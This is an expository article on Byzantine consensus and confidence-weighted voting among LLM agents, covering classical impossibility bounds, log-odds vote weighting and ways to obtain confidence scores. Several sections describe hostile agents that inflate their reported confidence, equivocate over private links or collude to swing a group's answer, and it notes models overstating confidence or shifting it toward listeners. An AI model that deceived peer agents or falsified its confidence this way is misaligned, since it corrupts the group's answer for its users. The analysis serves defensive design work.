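# Confidence-weighted Byzantine consensus among LLM agents

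## Byzantine faults and consensus among LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that produces answers and exchanges messages with other agents. Developers often give several agents the same question, hoping that the group will catch errors a single model would miss. The group must then return one answer, even though some agents may be wrong or hostile. Computer scientists call a participant *Byzantine* if it may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way, by error or by design. Since about 1980, they have studied how the other participants can still reach consensus. Confidence-weighted Byzantine consensus is a recent variant for LLM agents that weights each agent's vote by how certain the agent is, as reported by the agent or estimated.

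Suppose seven agents answer a mathematics question whose correct answer is 12. Four run on a strong model, two run on a weak one, and the seventh has instructions to mislead the others. Three of the strong agents answer 12. The fourth strong agent and both weak agents make the same mistake and answer 18, as does the hostile agent. A plain majority vote returns 18, by four votes to three.

This mix of agents comes from an experiment in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which used gpt-4o-mini as the strong model and gpt-3.5-turbo as the weak one on 100 mathematics problems. Before the agents exchanged messages, the strong ones were right about 80% of the time and the weak ones about 25%, so on average just under four of the seven agents had the right answer. Votes in such a group are often close enough that one hostile agent can change the result.

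### The Byzantine generals problem

The name comes from a story. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined an army camped around an enemy city, each division under its own general. The generals communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors. A traitor can do anything, including telling one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". Sending different messages to different peers in this way is *equivocation*. (Lamport later wrote that the main reason for the paper was to give the problem its new name.)

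The 1982 paper reduces the problem to one general, the commander, sending an order to the others, called lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. To make a joint decision, each general takes a turn as commander and sends his opinion to the others. The loyal generals then all have the same list of opinions, so they reach the same plan by applying the same rule, such as a majority vote.

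Modern accounts state the requirements for a group in which every party starts with a value of its own. Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, give three:

- Agreement: no two honest parties decide on different values.
- Validity: if all honest parties start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- Termination: every honest party eventually decides.

Consensus is trivial without a validity condition. *On the Validity of Consensus (Extended Version)* (2023) points out that a protocol in which every party always outputs the same predetermined value satisfies agreement and termination. A group of LLM agents could therefore satisfy both by giving the same fixed answer to every question.

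### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

Suppose messages are unsigned, so a sender can write anything in them, including false claims about what another agent said. Agent A sends its answer to B and C, which then tell each other what they received from A. One of the three may be Byzantine.

If A is honest, it sends 12 to both B and C. A Byzantine C can then tell B that A sent 18. B must still settle on 12, because honest agents have to accept an honest sender's value.

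If A is Byzantine, it can send 12 to B and 18 to C. C, now honest, tells B that A sent 18. B has received exactly the same messages as before, 12 from A and a report of 18 from C, so it has to settle on 12 again. By symmetry, C has to settle on 18, so two honest agents disagree. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, informally describes the difficulty as two parties accusing each other without proof while the third cannot decide whom to trust.

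The result extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose a protocol let 3f agents reach consensus when f of them are Byzantine. Three agents could then run the protocol by each simulating f of its agents. If one of the three were Byzantine, only f simulated agents would be faulty, so the protocol would still work. The three would then reach consensus despite one Byzantine agent, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

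That number is also enough. With four agents, the three receivers tell one another what the sender sent them, and each takes the majority of the three values it now holds. If the sender is honest and one receiver lies, each honest receiver has two true copies and one false one. If the sender is the liar, all three receivers are honest and end up with the same three values, so they choose the same value. Tolerating more faults requires more rounds of relaying. Seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine members, but passing on a single agent's value then takes three rounds, and the third alone requires 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

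### Signatures, timing and topology

Unforgeable signatures remove the ambiguity. If A has signed both "12" and "18", B and C can show each other the two messages, see that A equivocated, and apply the same fallback rule. Decentralized Thoughts gives Dolev and Strong's general theorem that, with signatures and messages that arrive on time, n parties can agree on one sender's value in t + 1 rounds even if t of them are Byzantine, for any t < n. Roughgarden notes in his lecture material that this does not contradict the one-third bound, because the proof of that bound assumes there is no public-key infrastructure, meaning no list of verification keys that everyone accepts beforehand.

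Consensus tolerates fewer faulty agents when every agent starts with its own answer. Katz says in a note that such agreement makes sense only if fewer than half the parties are corrupt, and leaves the reason as an exercise. Suppose half the agents start with 12, half start with 18, and all of them follow the protocol. Validity requires the output to be 12 if the agents with 12 are the honest ones, and 18 if the others are. The messages are identical in both cases, so no protocol can satisfy both requirements.

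Fault tolerance depends on timing as well as signatures. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies systems where the limit on message delay is either unknown in advance or holds only after some unknown time. In these systems, signatures no longer raise the number of tolerable faults. An agent cannot tell a slow peer from a silent one, so it may have to decide without hearing from f honest peers, while f of those it did hear from are lying.

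| Message delays | Agents needed without signatures | Agents needed with signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known limit (synchronous) | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 if each agent has its own answer; any f < n for one sender's value |
| Limit unknown, or valid only eventually (partially synchronous) | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| No limit (asynchronous) | No deterministic protocol survives even one crash | The same |

Work on LLM agents mostly assumes synchronous rounds. This assumption can fail because the time a model needs varies with the length of its answer. A peer with a five-minute limit cannot tell a model that needs ten minutes from one that has crashed.

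Many LLM systems are also built in a way that prevents equivocation. If all agents write to one shared transcript, they all read the same messages. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland's *CMSC 858K — Advanced Topics in Cryptography*, agreement is trivial with such a broadcast channel as long as fewer than half the parties are corrupt, because everyone can post a value and take the majority. The one-third bound is therefore relevant when agents send one another private messages, not when they share a transcript.

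The group's *topology*, meaning who can send messages to whom, then also matters. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classical condition for LLM agents that, besides 3f + 1 agents, the network needs a connectivity greater than 2f. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal cuts the network apart. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, connected seven LLM agents as a complete graph, a star, a tree, a chain, a random graph and a layered graph. The star, tree and chain each have connectivity 1, so without signatures none of them can guarantee agreement against even one Byzantine agent. In the star, a Byzantine hub can give every outer agent a different account of what the others sent. Signatures relax the condition, so that the honest agents only need to remain connected to one another.

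### Agreement is not correctness

Everything so far concerns whether the honest agents end up with the same value, not whether that value is true. Lamport and colleagues wanted the generals to avoid a bad plan as well as to agree, but did not try to define a bad plan. For computers, they noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to their problem only ensures that all processors use the same value.

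Majority voting among redundant processors assumes that all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Under that assumption, the working processors need only a common input to outvote the broken ones. LLM agents violate this assumption because two honest agents can give different answers to the same question, even if they are copies of one model.

In the seven-agent case, six agents follow the protocol, and they are split three to three between 12 and 18. Validity doesn't constrain the result here, because it applies only when all honest agents start with the same value. If the group settles on 18, it satisfies agreement, validity and termination, but its answer is wrong. If all six had made the same mistake, validity would have required the group to return 18, even if the seventh agent had the correct answer.

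Stricter versions of validity narrow the gap but don't close it. Feng, Zhang and their co-authors study "voting validity", which requires the output to be the most common input among the non-faulty parties. This is closer to what people expect of a vote. But the six honest agents above are tied, so they have no single most common answer, and even when there is one, it can be wrong.

Researchers have measured both agreement and accuracy in LLM groups, but the results are not comparable. Anand and Pappas asked agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, with no right answer and no preference among the numbers. They found that agents can fail to agree even when the classical conditions hold. Lee and colleagues assume that every question has one true answer and count how often agents give it. Most work on confidence weighting also measures accuracy this way, so we can infer little about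 its results from a classical guarantee of agreement.

The change of standard also brings an advantage. The impossibility argument for three agents depends on accusations that cannot be proved, because B cannot check what A sent to C. With a mathematics answer, an agent can work through the problem again and form a view of which answer is right. The classical bounds neither limit nor guarantee what a group gains from this, and there may be no gain, because an agent that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution.

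### Faulty and adversarial agents

LLM research uses "Byzantine" for two different kinds of agent. Lee and colleagues define a *faulty* agent as one that follows the protocol but gives wrong or noisy answers because of limited ability or internal error. An *adversarial* agent does not follow the protocol, and may give wrong answers on purpose or equivocate. Under these definitions, faulty agents still count as honest because they report what they actually produced. A better answer from a neighbour can also correct them.

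In classical theory, an agent is faulty if it departs from the protocol, and a wrong starting value is just another value. By this definition, the seven-agent group has one fault, which is within its limit of two. If the weak agents also count as faulty, the group has three faults, and without signatures it would need ten members to tolerate them.

The two ways of counting explain how Zheng and colleagues can report that LLM agents often exceed the one-third bound and stay reliable with six "malicious" agents out of seven. No protocol for Byzantine agreement can satisfy validity once half the agents may be adversarial, but the malicious agents in their pilot experiments were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo paired with GPT-4o-mini. On grade-school mathematics, the seven agents averaged 63% to 71% accuracy before any fault tolerance was applied. If the six malicious agents had always been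 wrong, that average could not have exceeded one in seven, or 14%. The experiment shows that a group can do well with many weak members that are often right, but it does not test six members that try to make the group fail.

An adversary chooses its behaviour to defeat the defence, whereas an accidental fault does not. Lamport and colleagues made this distinction for signatures. A scrambling function is enough to stop a broken processor from producing a valid signature by accident, but stopping a malicious operator requires real cryptography. Confidence scores give the adversary one more thing to falsify, and cryptography cannot prevent this, because a signature on a score of 0.95 proves which agent sent it but not that the agent has a 95% chance of being right.

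### From debate to weighted votes

LLM agents usually pool their answers through *multi-agent debate*. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic form. Each agent proposes an answer with its reasoning. In each of several rounds, every agent reads the others' latest responses and revises its own. An orchestrator, often another LLM call, then reads the final responses and produces one output.

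Debate can correct a wrong agent, but it also lets a hostile agent persuade the others. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Amayuelas and others in which a single adversary in a three-agent debate lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points. In Liu and colleagues' own test, three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer. The group's output turned from right to wrong on 28.30% of the tasks it had otherwise answered correctly, yet only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer abandoned it. Most of the damage therefore probably arose in the final decision rather than through persuasion. A simple majority vote would have done worse still, because the colluders would have held three of the five votes on every task if they all followed their instructions.

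Confidence weighting replaces that simple count with a weighted one. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a study of insider attacks on LLM groups, lists it among the current adaptations of Byzantine-resilient consensus, alongside filters that discard extreme values. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each agent answers the question.
2. Each answer receives a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct.
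3. Agents exchange answers and confidences along the links of their topology.
4. A formula turns each confidence into a voting weight. (Some protocols also set a minimum total weight, a weighted quorum, that an answer must reach.)
5. The group, or each agent for itself, settles on the answer with the best score.

Zheng and colleagues argue for confidence weighting on the grounds that traditional Byzantine consensus treats all agents equally, however reliable they are. The hope is that an agent likely to be wrong will report low confidence and so count for less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three agents that answered 12 each report 0.9, the strong agent that slipped reports 0.6, the two weak agents report 0.3 each, and the hostile agent falsely reports 1.0. If the group adds up the confidences, 12 beats 18 by 2.7 to 2.2, so the correct minority wins despite the hostile agent's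 false report. If the weak agents also report 0.9, the total for 18 rises to 3.4 and the group is wrong again.

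## How confidence is turned into voting weight

Adding up confidences, as in the seven-agent example, isn't the most accurate way to count weighted votes on yes/no questions. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) found that when people with the same goal but different abilities choose between two options, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Shapley and Grofman (1984) state the same theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

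### The log-odds weight

The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The question has two options, and exactly one is correct.
2. Before the vote, both options are equally likely to be correct.
3. Voter i picks the correct option with probability p_i, whichever option that is.
4. For a given correct option, the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake carries no information about another's.
5. The group knows every p_i.

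Suppose some agents vote yes and the rest vote no. If yes is correct, the probability of exactly these votes is the product of p_i over the yes voters, times the product of 1 − p_j over the no voters. If no is correct, every p becomes 1 − p and the reverse. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{votes}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{votes}\mid\text{no})}=\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{j\,\in\,\text{no}}\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

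Because both options started out equally likely, this ratio equals the odds that yes is correct. The group should answer yes when it exceeds 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{yes}}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;>\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{no}}\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the likelier option for every possible pattern of votes.

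A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A voter who is right less often gets a negative weight, so a yes from that voter counts as evidence for no. A judge with accuracy 0.3 is therefore as informative as one with accuracy 0.7, as Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a study of panels of LLM judges. If one option is more likely from the start, we add the logarithm of its prior odds to the sum once and leave the voters' weights unchanged.

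Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. With natural logarithms, their weights are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The four weaker voters have a combined weight of 1.622, so the strong voter outvotes them even when they all agree, and the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right only 78.6% of the time. This is the chance that the strong voter and at least two of the others are right (0.9 × 0.821), plus the chance that the strong voter is wrong and at least three of the others are right (0.1 × 0.475).

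Each voter's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the rest of the group. Six voters at 60% would have a combined weight of 2.433 and could overrule one voter at 90%. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, the two strong voters decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The group is then right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for either strong voter alone and 87.7% for a simple majority.

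### How much weighting gains

If all voters are equally accurate, and better than chance, they get equal weights and the rule reduces to a simple majority. Li has a theorem on what happens as they move apart. Write each accuracy as 1/2 + δ. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, caps the probability of a wrong group decision at e^(−E), so a larger exponent E means a lower cap. For K voters with accuracies close to one half, the exponent under log-odds weights exceeds the exponent under majority voting by approximately

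$$2K\cdot\mathrm{Var}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K)$$

The advantage thus grows with the spread of the accuracies and vanishes when they are equal.

This theorem compares upper bounds on the error rate, which can be far above the true rate. In the five-voter example, the bounds are 77% for majority voting and 67% for log-odds weights, while the true error rates are 21.4% and 10%. The true gain can also be zero even when the voters differ in accuracy. With accuracies of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, any two voters outweigh the third, so the log-odds rule always agrees with the majority and both rules are right 71.9% of the time. If the middle voter's accuracy drops to 0.55, the best voter outweighs the other two and is right 70% of the time, against 67.3% for the majority. In general, for an odd number of voters who all beat chance, majority voting is optimal as long as the smallest majority made up of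 the least accurate voters has at least as much weight as the remaining voters. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the conditions under which the two rules coincide.

Li also tested the rules on real panels of judges, who picked the better of two answers. Each judge's weight came from its accuracy on a separate half of the labelled pairs. On JudgeBench, with 38 judges, a simple majority was right on 70.4% of pairs, votes weighted by plain accuracy on 70.7%, and votes weighted by log-odds on 73.9%. On RewardBench, with 104 judges, the figures were 90.2%, 91.0% and 93.6%.

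Log-odds weights raised accuracy by about three and a half points each time. But using only the three most accurate judges, whose log-odds weights were nearly identical, raised it further, to 80.3% and 95.7%. Throwing away votes could not have raised accuracy if the theorem's assumptions had held. Shared errors among the judges are a likely reason it did, and errors in the estimated accuracies may have contributed.

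### Average accuracy and confidence on one question

Li bases each judge's weight on how often that judge is right overall. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025), which combines the answers of several LLMs, likewise defines an expert's competency as its average score over all questions. A confidence score, by contrast, applies to a single answer. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) puts this score into the same log-odds formula, so an agent's weight changes from question to question.

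Weighting votes by confidence on each question can be much more accurate than weighting them by average accuracy. Suppose three agents are each right 75% of the time. Each is right on 95% of questions about the half of the topics it knows well and 55% of questions about the other half, where it is close to guessing. Which topics an agent knows is independent of what the others know. Because the agents have equal average accuracy, weighting by that average is the same as a simple majority vote, which is right 84.4% of the time. If the agents can tell which questions they know and report 0.95 or 0.55 accordingly, their votes get weights of 2.944 or 0.201, and the group is right 91.0% of the time. This is the main attraction of confidence weighting for groups of LLM agents, which are often copies of one model and so have the same average accuracy.

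The 91.0% depends on the confidence reports being accurate. An agent that reports 0.9 on questions where it is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 2.197, more than five times the correct weight of 0.405.

Some evidence from people suggests that the gain is real. Meyen and colleagues put 21 students into seven groups of three. Each student watched a different rapid sequence of red and blue disks, and judged whether a fair coin or one that gives 60% red had produced it, with a confidence between 50% and 100%. The groups then discussed their answers and made a joint decision. Combining the individual reports by log-odds matched the accuracy of the groups' decisions, whereas a simple majority of the same reports was less accurate. The groups weighted their members somewhat more equally than the formula would. The set-up was favourable, however, because the separate sequences made the votes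 independent and earlier research had found people well calibrated on this task. Neither condition is guaranteed for LLM agents that read the same prompt.

### Four rules for counting confident votes

Protocols and studies of group decisions use four main rules:

- Sum of confidences: the answer with the highest total confidence wins.
- Sum of log-odds: each confidence c first becomes log(c/(1−c)), and the answer with the highest total wins.
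- Highest single confidence: the most confident agent decides.
- Highest average confidence: the answer whose supporters are most confident on average wins.

With only two agents, all four rules choose the more confident agent's answer. In larger groups they can choose different answers, as in these three invented votes on a yes/no question.

| Rule | Yes: 0.9. No: four agents at 0.6 | Yes: 0.9. No: six agents at 0.6 | Yes: 0.9 and 0.6. No: 0.8 |
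| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of confidences | No (2.4 to 0.9) | No (3.6 to 0.9) | Yes (1.5 to 0.8) |
| Sum of log-odds | Yes (2.20 to 1.62) | No (2.43 to 2.20) | Yes (2.60 to 1.39) |
| Highest single confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest average confidence | Yes (0.9 to 0.6) | Yes (0.9 to 0.6) | No (0.8 to 0.75) |

Adding up agents' confidences is close to counting their votes. On a yes/no question, an agent with a confidence of 0.5 has no information, but it still adds half as much to the total as an agent that is certain. In a group of three whose confidences all exceed 0.5, any two agents outvote the third, so the result is the same as in majority voting. That may be why weighting by plain accuracy gained so little in Li's experiment.

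The log-odds have the opposite problem, because they grow without limit. A confidence of 0.99 gets a weight of 4.6, 0.999 gets 6.9, and 1.0 has no finite weight. Under the convention of Meyen and colleagues, a voter with a confidence of 1.0 decides the answer alone, and two such voters on opposite sides cancel out. In the seven-agent example, the hostile agent's false report of 1.0 was not enough to win when confidences were summed, but it would decide the answer under this convention. A protocol that uses log-odds therefore needs a ceiling on confidence below 1.0.

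Using the highest single confidence ignores all the other agents, however many there are. Averaging can make an option lose because an additional agent supports it. In the last column, yes would have won with an average of 0.9, but it loses because another supporter with a confidence of 0.6 lowers the average to 0.75. Meyen and colleagues mention both following the most confident person and averaging confidences as departures from the mathematically optimal method.

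Even the log-odds rule is optimal only for two options. Liu and Etesami note this limit, and for questions with more options they find the weights by solving an optimisation problem. If a question has eleven possible answers, and an agent that errs is equally likely to give any of the ten wrong ones, then each wrong answer has probability (1−p)/10. The same derivation then gives a vote the weight log(10p/(1−p)).

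An agent with confidence 0.9 now gets a weight of 4.50 and one with 0.6 gets 2.71, so two agents at 0.6 that give the same answer outvote one at 0.9. An agent at 0.3 gets a positive weight of 1.46, whereas the yes/no formula would count its vote against its own answer. Matching answers are strong evidence here because independent mistakes rarely coincide. But in the seven-agent example, three honest agents made the same mistake, and this version of the formula would have given their agreement too much weight.

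### From a third of the agents to a third of the weight

So far the agents have had no reason to deceive one another, apart from the one false report of 1.0. The one-third limit for unsigned messages applies to the number of faulty participants. In *Reliable Distributed Information*, Bridgman (2018) uses their total weight instead, in a version of the problem that he developed with Vijay Garg. Every participant has a non-negative weight, the weights add up to 1, and everyone knows all of them. Faulty participants have a total weight of at most ρ. Bridgman gives a protocol for yes/no values that satisfies agreement, validity and termination whenever ρ is below 1/3.

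In outline, the protocol runs in rounds, each with a different coordinator, starting with the heaviest agents. In each round the agents exchange values, and an agent keeps its value if at least two thirds of the weight supports it. Otherwise it adopts the coordinator's value. The rounds continue until the coordinators' combined weight exceeds ρ, so at least one coordinator must be honest. After that agent's round, the honest agents all hold the same value and keep it.

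No protocol can work for every set of weights once ρ reaches 1/3, because equal weights reduce to the original problem, which has a one-third limit. Some sets of weights can tolerate a higher ρ. For example, if one agent has a weight of 0.6, four others have 0.1 each, and ρ is 0.4, then the heaviest agent cannot be among those that fail, and the others can follow it.

Weighting mostly changes which agents can fail without breaking consensus. Seven equally weighted agents can tolerate any two being Byzantine. If three of them instead have a weight of 1/4 each and the other four have 1/16 each, the group can tolerate all four light agents being Byzantine, since together they have only a quarter of the weight. But it can't tolerate two Byzantine heavy agents, because they have half the weight. Weighting therefore helps if the heavy agents are the trustworthy ones and makes things worse if they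 aren't.

Many protocols accept an answer once a quorum supports it. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes a protocol that requires signatures from 2f + 1 different agents. With 3f + 1 agents in total, any two such quorums share at least f + 1 agents, so at least one shared agent is honest.

The same argument works for weights. Let the total weight be 1, let the Byzantine agents have less than 1/3 of it, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be two quorums that each have more than 2/3. Adding their weights counts the overlap twice, and the two together cannot weigh more than 1, so

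$$w(Q_1\cap Q_2)=w(Q_1)+w(Q_2)-w(Q_1\cup Q_2)>\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}-1=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The Byzantine agents don't have enough weight to fill the overlap, so at least one honest agent belongs to both quorums. An honest agent votes for only one answer, so both quorums must have chosen the same one. The honest agents also have more than 2/3 of the weight, so they can form a quorum without Byzantine help if they all vote the same way. A threshold of just over one half would not be safe, because the overlap could then consist entirely of Byzantine agents.

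### Why the weights must be fixed before the vote

The proof assumes that both quorums use the same list of weights and that the Byzantine agents hold less than a third of the weight on that list. Neither assumption is guaranteed when agents report their own weights along with their votes.

With equal weights, four agents can tolerate one Byzantine agent. If the three honest agents report 0.6 and the Byzantine agent reports 0.95, the log-odds rule gives the Byzantine agent a weight of 2.944 out of 4.161, or 71% of the total. If one honest agent answers 12 and the other two answer 18, the Byzantine agent can use private links to vote 12 to the first and 18 to the others. The agent that answered 12 then counts 81% of the weight for 12, while the other two count 90% for 18. Both answers reach a two-thirds quorum, and the Byzantine agent is the only member of both quorums.

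The proof doesn't hold when the total is the sum of confidences either. An agent that reports 1.0 against three reports of 0.6 has 36% of the total, more than a third. The one-third limit can be a reasonable assumption about which agents will fail if weights are fixed in advance, but if weights arrive with the votes, the adversary chooses its share of the total.

Private messages also let an agent report a confidence of 0.95 to one peer and 0.55 to another. The two peers then work with different totals, so adding the weights of their quorums is no longer valid in the proof. Bridgman faces this problem when he updates weights between votes. All correct participants must hold identical weights, so none can change its list alone. Before anyone's weight drops, his procedure uses the old weights to run a separate Byzantine agreement on whether each participant has misbehaved.

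Applying that to confidence would require one extra agreement per agent for every question, before the vote. A shared transcript achieves the same consistency with less overhead. In both cases, every honest agent ends up with the same confidence values, but those values can still be false, and the Byzantine agent above keeps its 71%.

Several proposals for LLM groups nevertheless compute weights afresh. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (2025) explicitly replaces equal votes or fixed trust assumptions with weights based on response quality and trust. Its simulations show lower latency and higher throughput than three earlier protocols, but these results don't substitute for the missing condition. Zheng and colleagues' protocol, CP-WBFT, sets weights by probing each agent's confidence. Lee and colleagues object that this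 implicitly assumes Byzantine agents report their confidence honestly.

One fix is to keep confidence out of the agreement step. The agents first use an ordinary protocol with equal weights to agree on a list of everyone's answers and confidences, and then each applies the same counting rule to the list. As long as fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine, all honest agents return the same answer. However, this method can violate validity, which requires that if all honest agents start with the same answer, they return it. If three honest agents answer 12 with a confidence of 0.6 and a Byzantine agent reports 18 with 0.95, the log-odds rule returns 18 by 2.94 to 1.22. Confidence weighting is meant to let one well-informed agent overrule several unsure ones, but validity forbids this when the unsure agents are all the honest ones and they agree.

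## Where an agent's confidence score comes from

The voting rules so far take each agent's confidence score as given. An agent, or the software that runs it, can get this score in four main ways: ask the model for a percentage, use the probabilities the model gives to its words, measure how often repeated answers agree, or train a classifier on the model's internal activations.

Suppose a model is asked how many edges an octahedron has (the correct answer is 12). In this invented example, it replies with just a number 60% of the time and with a full sentence, such as "An octahedron has 12 edges", the other 40%. In either format, it answers 12 with probability 0.7, 18 with probability 0.2 and 8 with probability 0.1.

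### A stated percentage

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one in the prompt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this by prompting models for their best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that it was correct. In some variants, the model gave the probability in a separate turn, or listed several guesses with a probability for each. In others, it chose a phrase such as "likely", which the researchers converted into a number using either a survey of 123 people or the model's past accuracy with that phrase.

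This needs only the model's text output and adds a few words or one short call. The protocol also needs a rule for replies without a usable number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted them as random guesses with 25% confidence, because its questions had four options.

In the octahedron example, the model might write "12" and "0.95". The 0.95 need not match the 70% of its replies that contain 12, because the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its reply. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that stated confidence can be right on average without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular question. They also cite evidence that stated confidence shifts towards what the listener seems to prefer, which is a problem when agents read one another's messages. Models also tend to overstate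 their confidence, according to *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023).

### Token probabilities and P(True)

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y with tokens t₁ to t_m, given the prompt x, is the product

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

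The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the score is almost free. But many commercial services don't return them.

If each word in the example is one token and only the opening and the number are uncertain, the reply "12" has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the full sentence has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The two replies mean the same thing but get different scores, and neither score equals 0.7, the probability of the number 12.

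Long answers tend to score low because their scores are products of more factors below 1. A common correction takes the m-th root of the product. This raises the five-word sentence to 0.78 and leaves "12" at 0.42, so the short reply now scores lower. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that the correction has little theoretical justification. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final number also depends on that reasoning, and this probability can be close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong.

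Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the resulting score P(True). Their procedure has three steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Show the model the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. Take the probability of "(A)" as the confidence.

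If the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.8 after seeing "12", its confidence is 0.8. The extra call takes little compute because the model only has to read a short text and produce one label. Kadavath and colleagues got better results on short-answer tasks when they first showed the model five of its own samples, but those samples have to be generated first. Without worked examples in the prompt, scores typically stayed close to 50%. When a service hides token probabilities, one can ask the true-or-false question repeatedly and count the replies, as Tian and colleagues did.

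### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling also needs only text. The software puts the same question to the model n times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and the confidence in an answer is the share of samples that give it. Of ten samples of the octahedron question, we would expect about seven to give 12, for a confidence of 0.7. Tian and colleagues used ten samples and found that 20 brought no meaningful improvement with gpt-3.5-turbo. With ten samples each, seven agents would have to generate 70 full answers to a single question.

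Counting requires a way to recognise that "12" and "An octahedron has 12 edges" are the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues put two replies in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a smaller language model trained for such comparisons. In a check on 300 hand-labelled replies, this model was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. They then add up the probabilities of the replies in each group c and compute the *semantic entropy*:

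$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x)$$

The entropy is zero when all replies have the same meaning and rises as they spread over more meanings. In the example, it is 1.47 if each of the six possible replies counts separately, and 0.80 after grouping them into 12, 18 and 8.

Semantic entropy is calculated per question rather than per answer, so it is 0.80 whether this agent sends the group 12 or 18. It can show that an agent is unsure, but it isn't the probability that the agent's answer is correct, so a protocol cannot use it in the log-odds formula without an arbitrary conversion.

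*Semantic density* gives each answer its own score from 0 to 1. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, generate M different reference answers and compare the agent's answer y* with each of them:

$$SD(y_*\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,K(y_*,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i},\qquad K=1-P(\text{contradictory})-\tfrac12P(\text{unrelated})$$

Here p_i is the probability of reference answer y_i. A small language model estimates the two probabilities in K. K is 1 when the answers have the same meaning, 1/2 when they are unrelated, and 0 when they contradict each other.

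If all six possible replies serve as references and the comparisons are perfect, the answer 12 scores 0.70 and 18 scores 0.20. But Qiu and Miikkulainen's algorithm uses length-corrected probabilities, which favour the long replies and change the scores to 0.48 and 0.29. The ranking is still right, but the score for 12 no longer matches the 70% of the time that the agent gives that answer. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean an even chance of being correct either, because an answer unrelated to every reference gets 0.5. Qiu and Miikkulainen aimed only for a score that rises with the probability of being correct.

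The main experiments used ten reference answers, though four worked nearly as well in most cases. The method needs token probabilities. A variant counts repeated samples instead, but it requires many more samples.

*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses the same name for a different quantity, the average similarity between all pairs of sampled replies. This avoids token probabilities but again gives one score per question. Neither density nor entropy can detect an error that the model repeats every time. Knowlton and colleagues think this is why their method helped less on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions where many failures came from a false premise that the model stated confidently and consistently.

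### Hidden-state probes

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict whether an answer is correct. To build one, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, record an activation vector h for each reply, and fit the classifier to the results. With logistic regression, a simple choice, the confidence is

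$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where w and b are the fitted weights. If w·h + b is 1.1 for the reply "12", its confidence is 0.75.

Once trained, a probe adds very little computation per answer. Lin and colleagues report that some probes can predict semantic entropy from a single run, which avoids repeated sampling. But a probe needs access to activations, which many deployed agents don't provide. Qiu and Miikkulainen object that such methods also need labelled data for each task and separate training for each model.

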